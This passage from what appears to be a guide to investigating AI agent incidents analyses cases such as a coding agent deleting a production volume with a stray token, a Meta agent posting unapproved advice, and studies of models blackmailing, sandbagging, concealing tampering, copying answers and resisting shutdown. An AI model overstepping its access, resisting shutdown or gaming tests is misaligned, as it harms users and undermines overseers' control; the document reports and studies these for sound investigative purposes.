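Amazon argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same issue. That is true as far as permissions go, because the role would have allowed anyone who held it to delete the environment. But having the same permission doesn't show how often different users of that role would choose to delete it.

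Suppose an engineer with this role would choose deletion in 1 of 1,000 repairs and an AI tool in 20 of 1,000, and that somebody stops half of these attempts. The engineer would cause 0.5 outages per 1,000 repairs and the tool 10. Correcting the role's permissions would reduce both rates to zero, so Amazon would be right that the role was necessary for the outage, but using the AI tool would still have made an outage 20 times as likely. The tool's involvement was a "coincidence" only if the two rates are about equal, and to show that, Amazon would have to compare engineers and the tool with the same permissions.

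Misconfigured access can explain why the deletion was possible and perhaps why nobody stopped it. It can also explain why the deletion did so much harm, since a role with access to only one component could not have deleted anything outside it.

The newspaper's sources haven't established a model error either. Engineers often delete and rebuild an environment for good reasons. If the information given to Kiro wrongly described this one as disposable, deleting it may have been a sound choice. An investigator would need the task, the tool's input, the role's permissions and the approval log. Amazon probably has much of this, because it says it reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, but its public statement includes none of it.

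Amazon's peer review rule doesn't settle whether the role was the whole problem. If it was, correcting the role would be enough, whereas peer review also guards against bad decisions by people and tools with the right access. But The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that senior engineers in Amazon's retail business now have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Some managers at Amazon evidently treat such changes as a distinct risk, though the retail rule isn't evidence of what happened at AWS in December.

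### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case is better documented, because the customer and one of its suppliers both published detailed accounts. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent ran into the mismatched credential and decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion only after making that decision, and it found the stray token.

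Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He believed it could do nothing else, and says Railway's setup process gave no warning that it could do more.

| Authority of the token | Subject | Action | Object | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Somebody managing domains | Add or remove | Web domains | Wherever the company's services ran |
| Granted | Anyone who had the token | Any operation | Everything in the account | All |
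| Used | The coding agent | Delete | A storage volume | Production |

The authority the agent used differs from the intended authority in subject, action and object, while in the firm's case only the object differed. The agent had this authority only because the token was in a file it could read, not because anyone gave it the token for its task. An inventory of granted authority therefore has to include every credential the agent can reach.

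Railway's reply came from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms much of Crane's account but disagrees about the tokens and the backups:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full authority | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | The interface deleted production data without confirmation | It did, as it would for any script with a valid token. The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
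| Backups | They disappeared with the volume, and the latest usable copy was three months old | Separate disaster backups existed, and Railway recovered all the data |

Crane wrote just over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. The data later came back, which made his account of the permanent damage out of date, but his customers had already spent a Saturday without their booking records.

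The narrower tokens that Railway points to might not have prevented this loss. Crane needed a token limited to domain operations, but the tokens Abdelwahab describes limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment. He mentions detailed permissions only for third-party apps that act for a user. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. If so, choosing the "right scope" would have prevented the loss only if the token had covered a different environment.

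The missing undo period is a clearer process failure, because Railway had a realistic alternative. Its dashboard already delayed deletions, using software described in an earlier post by Abdelwahab. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to its programming interface (*Undoable deletes*, 2026). With that delay in place, the agent would have made the same decision, but Crane could have undone the deletion.

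Each party's account also reflects what it has at stake. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Abdelwahab writes that people understand the difference between production and test environments, but agents often don't. That may be true in general, but in this case a person, Crane, didn't know what his own token could do.

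The agent's instructions were also less clear than press reports suggested. The rule it quoted in its "confession" prohibits destructive `git` commands, such as a forced push, unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, not with `git`. Crane says his project had safety rules too, so an investigator would need to see their exact wording before concluding that the agent broke an explicit prohibition.

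The case for a model error doesn't depend on that wording, because nobody had asked for a deletion, the agent could have reported the credential problem, and it went looking for access that its task did not provide. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If its input had labelled the volume as test data, that wrong guess would be an environment error. But a false label would not explain why the agent deleted a volume without being asked, or why it used a token meant for something else.

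## Checking what the human reviewer could see and do

The firm's administrator gave the agent broad access, assuming that a person would check every deletion. After the loss, the approval log shows only that the colleague clicked yes. The investigator still has to find out what he saw, what he knew and what would have happened if he had clicked no.

A human check is *workable* if a competent reviewer in the same position would usually stop a bad action without also blocking most of the good ones. Six facts help to decide this:

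| What to establish | Where to look | Answer in the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | A saved copy of the request, or a reproduction in the same version of the harness | One delete command, with buttons for yes and no |
| Whether it showed consequences or only the next command | The request, compared with what the command changed | Only the command. It gave no date of last use and no warning about backups |
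| How much time the reviewer had | Timestamps, calendars and the number of requests that day | A few seconds during a meeting |
| What the reviewer knew | The reviewer's job, training and earlier messages | He didn't know which database the accounts department used |
| How often refusal was right | A sample of past requests that somebody examines again | About one request in 200 |
| What refusing cost | What the harness did after a no, and how colleagues reacted to earlier refusals | The job stopped, and he had to find the employee |

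The colleague needed to see the command's consequences as well as the command itself, because the name `customers_archive` alone would have given him little reason to stop even if he had read it. Anthropic has added information about consequences to Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this model now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. A person approving the same command needs that information just as much.

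The effect of refusing an action depends on what the harness does next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to one more attempt. Refusing on the firm's screen ended the job, so a reviewer who was only slightly doubtful had much less reason to refuse.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

People who have to approve many requests may stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Automation complacency, as in the Tempe crash, can instead set in when someone has almost nothing to do. Reducing the number of requests would help with approval fatigue but might make complacency worse.

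The best-known figure is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Ji and colleagues cite it as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. It comes from Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, which doesn't break it down by type of command or give the number of approved actions that were harmful. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure shows that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the harness asks for approval of every file write and every shell command, and most of these are probably harmless. Suppose 70 requests out of 1,000 deserve refusal, and compare two reviewers:

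| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and never makes a mistake | 930 | 70 | 0 |
| Refuses 7% at random without reading | 930 | about 5 | about 65 |

Both approve 93%. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the *catch rate*, the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses.

The same approval rate would be alarming where bad actions are common. In UnderSpecBench, for example, the agents overstepped in at least 55.8% of the runs in which they acted. A reviewer who approved 93% of those runs would have stopped at most one in eight of the oversteps.

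Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users approve the prompts by reflex. But a plan covers a whole job, and users may reject one just because they prefer another approach, so rejection is probably right more often for plans than for single commands.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence, because it measured how often reviewers caught dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

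The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would produce a similar pattern. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may not have understood it, or may have cared little about a test environment that held none of their own work. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The study doesn't show how often developers would approve such a command on their own systems.

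Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier engineering post, it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. When tested on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A human approver can make the same mistake, as the employee's colleague did when he assumed that the employee had named the database.

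Careful reading may also take more time than the job allows. A developer who gets 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, one arrives every five working days on average. An employer who expects this level of care has to allow time for it.

The investigator should also check whether the reviewer was asked for approval at all. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A missing approval may therefore mean that nobody was asked for one.

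### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

When a reviewer accepts bad advice from an AI system, they may have trusted it too much, as investigators often conclude, or they may have followed it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems.

Their method assumes that a person first forms a judgement, then sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Cases where the two agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. The method then compares four scores:

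- *R₀*, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own judgement.
- *R*, the benchmark: the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information.
- *Rᵐ*: the best expected score for somebody who follows the AI as often as the real person did.
- *B*: the real person's score.

The possible gain from combining person and AI is Δ = *R* − *R₀*. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two losses:

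reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

Suppose the firm gives a reviewer 100 databases and asks whether each is safe to delete. The reviewer and the AI agree on 74, and their shared answer is right for 66 of them. On the other 26 they disagree, and the AI is right on 14 and the reviewer on 12. The AI alone would get 80 right and the reviewer alone 78, so *R₀* is 80%. Suppose also that the records contain enough information to settle every disagreement, which makes *R* 92%.

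| | Followed the AI | Kept own answer | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 14 times, 14 right | 12 times, 12 right | 92 |
| Best at the observed reliance level | 17 times, 14 right | 9 times, 9 right | 89 |
| What the reviewer did | 17 times, 11 right | 9 times, 6 right | 83 |

The reviewer followed the AI in 17 of 26 disagreements, when 14 would have been best. Following it too often lowered accuracy by three percentage points, and choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it lowered accuracy by another six. The possible gain, Δ, is 12 points, so the reliance loss is 3/12, or 25% of that gain, and the discrimination loss is 6/12, or 50%. The team achieved the remaining 25% by getting 83 right instead of the AI's 80.

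A warning to trust the AI less could therefore recover at most three points. Helping the reviewer recognise bad advice, for instance by showing when somebody last used each database, could recover up to six, even if the reviewer followed the AI just as often.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and people did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly.

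In another reanalysed experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that participants would have done better by accepting all its answers, and even ideal use of their own judgement would have added very little to those answers. Even an attentive reviewer can't improve much on the AI's answers without useful information that the AI lacks.

A firm can rarely calculate these losses from an ordinary approval log, because the log doesn't record what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's proposal. The firm would have to collect those judgements on a sample of cases where it later learns the right answer. *R* is also hard to estimate when every case is different, and the estimate will be too high if it assumes the reviewer could have predicted every outcome. Even good estimates describe a series of decisions, so they can't show which kind of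 loss caused a particular failure.

### The Meta incident

In March 2026 an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal messages and an incident report, says the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Futurism reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

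Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson pointed out that a person had made the technical change, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". The explanation makes three claims:

| Meta's claim | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The employee knew that a bot had written the answer, because a footer said so and the employee's own reply showed it | The employee had a reason to be careful | Whether the page also showed that no person had checked the answer |
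| The agent did nothing except provide an answer | A person changed the access | Why the agent could post unapproved, and why the answer was wrong |
| Other checks would have prevented the exposure | A missing check was probably a necessary factor | Which checks the employee could have made, and whether they would have revealed the mistake |

The footer is the weakest part of this defence because it identified the author but not the consequences of following the advice. Employees may also reasonably assume that a colleague who asks an agent for help reads the answer before it appears under the question. To test Meta's explanation, an investigator would need the page as the employee saw it and the screen where the employee changed the access. Meta's case is fairly strong if that screen listed everyone who would gain access to the data, but if it showed only a technical setting, the employee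 had little chance of noticing the problem there.

The missing approval also needs an explanation, because Meta would need a different repair for each possible cause. The harness may have required approval but failed to enforce it, or it may have let the agent post freely while the engineer expected a private answer. An explicit instruction not to post would point towards a model error, provided it reached the model.

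An approval step would have prevented the exposure only if the engineer had noticed the mistake. Meta could test this by giving the answer to several engineers who haven't heard about the incident and asking whether they would post it. If nearly all would, posting it without approval broke the rules but probably contributed little to the exposure.

Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that led to the breach. Meta's public statement mentions only the employee's failure to check, so it is incomplete by the company's own account.

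### When the system asks and the human is wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended both stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

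The car had a way to ask, someone replied, and the car waited for the reply. Those are most of the conditions for a working clarification channel, but the car would have done better to stay where it was. Asking helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the system would be on its own.

The assistant's answer was wrong, but the preliminary report doesn't explain why. The investigator would need to know what images the assistant in Michigan received, how much time there was to reply and how many other cars the assistant was handling. The design of the exchange also matters, because one word from a person was enough to send the car past a bus it had already stopped for, although waiting would have caused only a short delay. Waymo could have required a second look before the car moved, at least when the car's sensors still detected flashing lights or a stop arm.

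The most direct test would be to show other trained assistants the same images, mixed in with ordinary requests and under the same time limit. If nearly all of them see the signals, the original assistant probably made an individual mistake. If many also answer "No", the images or the interface were inadequate.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but two days after its preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

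Other evidence suggests that the problem is wider than one assistant. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in Austin by late January, including at least four after a November software update meant to fix the problem. In December Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026.

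These figures make it unlikely that retraining one person would solve the problem, unless the records show that remote assistants gave wrong answers in many of the other cases too. The assistant in the January case may still have been at fault. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, and five other vehicles did pass the same bus that morning. But even a good overall record wouldn't explain why Waymo's car stopped and then drove on.

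### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had little control over. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

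One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on human error.

The operators did make a mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. No indicator showed that somebody had left valves in the backup system closed two days earlier. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended better control room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

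The commission's statement may be accurate, but like those of Amazon and Meta, it singles out one necessary factor. Elish argues that people who look only at the operator miss the choices of designers, managers and regulators who had at least as much control, though she doesn't claim that operators are blameless.

The concept can be misused as well. Any reviewer who approves something harmful can claim to be a crumple zone, and some reviewers do neglect checks that would have worked. The Tempe operator, for example, could have watched the road however poor Uber's supervision was. To separate neglect from an unworkable check, the investigator can compare the reviewer with other people in the same position:

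| Evidence | Suggests an unworkable check | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers get the same screen and the same time | Most of them approve too | Most of them refuse |
| Records of similar requests | Colleagues miss about as many bad ones | Colleagues catch most of them |
| What the reviewer was doing | Other work that a manager had assigned | Something unrelated to the job |
| Earlier complaints | Reviewers had reported an unclear screen or too many requests | Nobody had reported a problem, and reviewers had time to read |
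| Earlier refusals | They caused long delays or criticism | They were easy, and colleagues used them |

The first comparison is usually the most informative, but people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention than they would during ordinary work. If even they approve the bad request, the screen is probably inadequate. If they refuse it, an attentive person could have caught the problem, but the investigator still has to find out whether the reviewer's workload allowed that much attention.

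Suppose the firm shows the colleague's request, mixed in with 50 ordinary requests, to 20 employees who do similar work. When the screen shows only the delete command, 3 of the 20 refuse. Another 20 employees also see that the accounts department read the database the day before, and 16 refuse. The colleague was careless not to read the database's name before he clicked yes, but most people who did read it also approved the deletion, so his carelessness probably made little difference to the loss. An approver who knew the databases might well have recognised the wrong name, and the firm could have sent the request to the employee who had asked for the job.

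## Rerunning the case with one thing changed

The firm tested its approval screen by changing what the screen showed and counting how many employees refused. It can test the agent the same way, with a controlled rerun. Such a rerun is the strongest test an investigator has, because it can prove a favoured explanation wrong.

### Restoring the case

Repeating the job once shows very little, so the investigator has to compare failure rates:

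1. Restore the saved state on an isolated machine. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate alarming behaviour in models, gives the minimum as the message history and snapshots of the file system. Dummy credentials should replace the real ones. In a faithful copy of the PocketOS project, an agent could find the same working token again.
2. Run the original case many times without changing it. The share of runs that end in the same failure is the *base failure rate*.
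3. Change one condition and repeat the same number of runs. Alternate them with runs of the original version, in case the provider updates the model in the meantime.
4. Compare the two rates.

The comparison shows less when the failure is rare in unchanged runs. If the agent deletes the archive in 30 of 100 unchanged runs and in 2 of 100 when the instruction names the right database, the wording clearly made a difference. If it deletes the archive in 2 of 100 unchanged runs and in none of 100 with the new wording, the difference could easily be chance.

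A rerun can start from the beginning of the job or from the model's input just before the decisive step. Starting just before that step takes less computation and keeps everything the model had received by then. It suits a narrow question, such as whether the date of last use would have changed the agent's choice. Testing a new instruction requires a run from the beginning, because the agent might have taken different steps from the start.

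### Changing one condition at a time

UnderSpecBench followed this design when it varied the instruction and kept the environment fixed. The firm can do the same with each condition it suspects:

| Condition | Change in the firm's case | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Name `customers_2023` | The new prompt may also be longer or sterner |
| Clarification channel | Add a tool for questions, neutrally described | The prompt may still discourage questions |
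| Reward text | Accept a justified stop as a good result | Other phrases may still demand a finished job |
| Permissions | Remove the right to delete the archive | The deletion is now impossible, so only attempts are informative |
| Harness | Run the same model in another harness | The new harness brings its own system prompt and tools |
| Model | Run another model in the same harness | Somebody may have tuned the prompt for the original model |

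*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns of three problems with such changes. An edit may be incomplete. For example, if the instruction now names `customers_2023` but a note in the agent's memory still contains the phrase "the old database", the agent has both descriptions. An edit may also have side effects, as when a clearer prompt makes the agent more cautious about everything. Finally, factors can interact, so a change that has no effect by itself may matter once something else has changed. In the firm's earlier reruns, adding a channel for questions hardly helped until the prompt also permitted questions.

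Small changes can have large effects. The same post describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues that put Claude Opus 4.1 in a fictional scenario. The model blackmailed people in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, had to write a prompt that would improve another model's mathematics. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

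### Replacing the model

Reason's *substitution test* is an older version of the model swap, used to investigate human error. The investigator imagines another person with similar training and experience in the same situation. If that person would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual makes little sense. Investigators have to imagine swapping people or put the case to colleagues, as the firm did with its approval screen, but they can actually swap models and count the failures.

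The choice of substitute matters because Reason's test compares a person with peers, not with the best in the profession. If only a much stronger model gets the job right, the firm has learned how to avoid the failure, but not that its own model was unusually bad. If several comparable models fail about equally often, the process is the likelier cause, though the models may all share a flaw because developers train them in similar ways. The panel of independent human readers helps check for this.

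*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows why it is worth swapping the model even when the process seems the obvious cause. In the study, seven models faced dilemmas in which they could choose an improper shortcut. DeepSeek chose it in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose it in 200 dilemmas each. Pressure did not cause shortcuts in most of the models, though someone who tested only DeepSeek would conclude that pressure was the cause.

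DeepSeek's results also depended on the prompt, which used what the study calls a "human-impulse" framing. With an "assistant" framing, there was one shortcut in 700 dilemmas. High rates therefore required both a susceptible model and a particular kind of prompt. The evidence is limited because the models only stated what they would do, and each of DeepSeek's percentages is based on 20 conversations.

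### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

AI safety researchers use similar reruns to find out why a model did something alarming, a practice called *model forensics*. *Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then tests them by changing the environment. The written reasoning may not reflect why the model acted, but in the first step it only has to suggest explanations. Because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, Singh and colleagues rely on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

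They mainly ask whether a harmful action was a mistake or *misalignment*. They call it misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and a mistake if the system caused the harm without realising it. This differs from asking whether the process or the model was at fault. A mistake can come from a bad instruction or a weak model, so a finding of "no misalignment" doesn't rule out a fault in the model. However, the same reruns can help answer both questions.

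Singh and colleagues practised on six environments, which are simulated jobs where models behave in worrying ways. The paper and the group's posts about the work describe cases such as these:

| Simulated job | Worrying behaviour | What the tests suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a code change that old errors are blocking | Kimi K2 Thinking avoided fixing the errors, against its instructions | A tendency towards less effort |
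| Take an arithmetic test whose documentation penalises high scores | DeepSeek R1 scored badly on purpose | Confusion about what the user wanted |
| Improve a funding email for a company with a hidden surveillance business | Kimi K2.5 disclosed the business to investors | Several motives, with ethical concerns the strongest |
| Report on an evaluation that an earlier copy of the model claims to have tampered with | DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering | Consistency with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it |

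In the first case, the model took a forbidden workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work it would take to fix the errors. The model took the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding the work. If it had instead misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have said that a third party in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, but it never said this.

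The researchers then tested for misalignment by letting the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A model that was hiding a known violation should have preferred a narrow review after taking the workaround. They never saw this pattern, but they interpret that result cautiously because the model may have misunderstood the choice or realised it was being tested.

Testing factors separately can miss one whose effect is hidden by stronger factors, as the funding email shows. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz found that Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance business in 65% of runs. Replacing the description of that business with harmless material lowered the rate to 0%. Removing only the ethical content lowered it to 35%, while changes aimed at legal worries or at protecting investors each took off about ten percentage points. Removing several of these together brought the rate down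 to about 3%. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it did have an effect once several stronger factors were gone. If a factor seems to have no effect, investigators should therefore test it again after fixing the largest one.

The model's own explanations would have been a poor substitute for these tests. They cited many motives at once, and the ethical one was not the most frequent, even though removing the ethical content made the biggest difference.

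### Did confusion explain o3's low scores?

The arithmetic test led to a dispute about OpenAI's o3. The test's documentation said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning". Researchers call deliberately scoring low *sandbagging*, and here a model might do it to be deployed or to avoid being changed. But in its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 often quoted a sentence about determining whether the model could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

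Kroiz and Singh rewrote the material to make the user's intention clearer. Sandbagging fell from 31.6% to 0% in o3 and from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1, and 4.2% is about the rate they would expect from ordinary errors. They concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour in both models.

Critics replied that confusion could not explain everything seen in o3. In other experiments, o3 had stopped sandbagging only after a lot of explicit instruction not to. A behaviour that declines gradually as instructions become more forceful could come from confusion, but it could also come from a model that wants to be deployed and gives way to stronger orders. The critics also suspected that some set of edits can remove almost any bad behaviour. The researchers answered that they had developed their edits on R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. But they regretted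 the wording of their conclusion and accepted that confusion was consistent with the evidence but far from proven.

The edits also changed several things at once. They removed the misleading sentence, made the documentation longer and marked the penalty as something models should ignore or would not see. The last change could reduce sandbagging whether the model had been confused or had understood the penalty and acted on it. A cleaner test would remove the misleading sentence and leave the penalty as prominent as before.

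### The shutdown dispute

The best-documented disagreement of this kind is about models that resist being switched off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working.

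Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. With an instruction in the user's message to allow it, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt instead. In some conditions, resistance reached 97% despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

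Researchers at Google DeepMind, two of whom later advised Singh and Kroiz, had examined a similar setup in 2025. They suspected that the models did not know which of two orders came first, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes without any earlier instruction about it | 7% |
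| The user says in advance that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| The user adds that the shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, with 500 runs each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation did.

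The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The DeepMind researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save answers first, so their 7% compliance rate doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. They also did not test Grok 4, where most of the remaining resistance occurred. Both groups found that a clear instruction almost eliminated the behaviour in o3.

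### Why a prompt that works doesn't prove ambiguity

A serious objection to the DeepMind explanation is that stopping a behaviour with a new prompt doesn't show that ambiguity caused it. A model could understand that the user wants it to allow a shutdown and interfere anyway, because it has a strong tendency to finish its task. A more forceful order might then outweigh that tendency without making anything clearer. Similarly, if the firm added "never delete `customers_archive`", the deletions would probably stop whether or not "the old database" had been ambiguous.

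Some of the evidence favours misunderstanding. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply in the version with advance warning, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The result for a shutdown after the last problem is less helpful. It counts against a general drive to stay switched on, but a model with a strong tendency to finish would also comply once it had finished.

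For Grok 4, by contrast, the force of the order seems to have mattered much more than its clarity. Thorstad reports that resistance was still 67% when the instruction made clear that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. That wording settles which order comes first, yet it lowered the rate by only five percentage points. Resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction".

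Thorstad draws a milder conclusion, noting that the persistent problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, in a single kind of task where resisting did no significant harm. But he is asking whether such results support predictions of catastrophe, which requires much more evidence than a finding about one run. To someone investigating a single failure, Grok 4's behaviour after the clarified instruction looks like a model error, even though a stronger prompt would have prevented most of it.

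A rerun can establish that better wording would have reduced the failures, and so that the lack of it was a contributing factor. Showing that the original instruction was underspecified also requires independent readers. The difference affects the repair. Clarifying the instruction removes the problem if the model misread it. But if the model tends to finish tasks no matter what, the new sentence covers only the case it mentions, and the vendor still has to correct the tendency.

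Whoever chooses the new wording can also keep trying prompts until one gives the result they want. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts with 20 runs each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. The chance that at least one prompt shows no failures is about 93%. The investigator should therefore test the chosen wording on a fresh set of runs before reporting its effect.

### Varying many conditions at once

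*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applied the method on a much larger scale. The researchers work at or with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They built 11 environments where a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended switching it off. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

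Six factors were *strategic*, meaning that they changed what a goal-driven system would gain from misbehaving. Examples are a conflict between its goals and those of the people, or a threat to replace it. The other six were *non-strategic*, such as the date in the scenario or an instruction to consult people. The researchers estimated the effects with a Bayesian logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − … − *c*₁₂))

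Here *b* sets the starting rate for a model in an environment, and each *c* is the effect of one factor, measured as a proportional change in the *odds* (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). A rise from 1% to 5% therefore counts as a far larger effect than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic and non-strategic factors explained roughly equal amounts of the behaviour, with strategic factors accounting for 30% to 70% of it in most models. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict with people over goals, multiplied the odds of the behaviour by about 1.5. Instructions against disapproved actions and instructions about acting independently were among the strongest non-strategic factors.

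An equal split between the two groups doesn't mean the model and the process were equally at fault. All 12 factors belong to the environment, so an investigation at work would count them all as conditions of the process. UK AISI acknowledges that the split also depends on which factors the researchers chose. It sees the results as partial support for the view that such behaviour reflects genuine misalignment, while the paper stresses that other explanations remain possible.

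In one environment, for example, the unsanctioned behaviour was not sending an urgent email the user had requested. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models there. But in the transcripts, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which may have been a reasonable response to the conflict.

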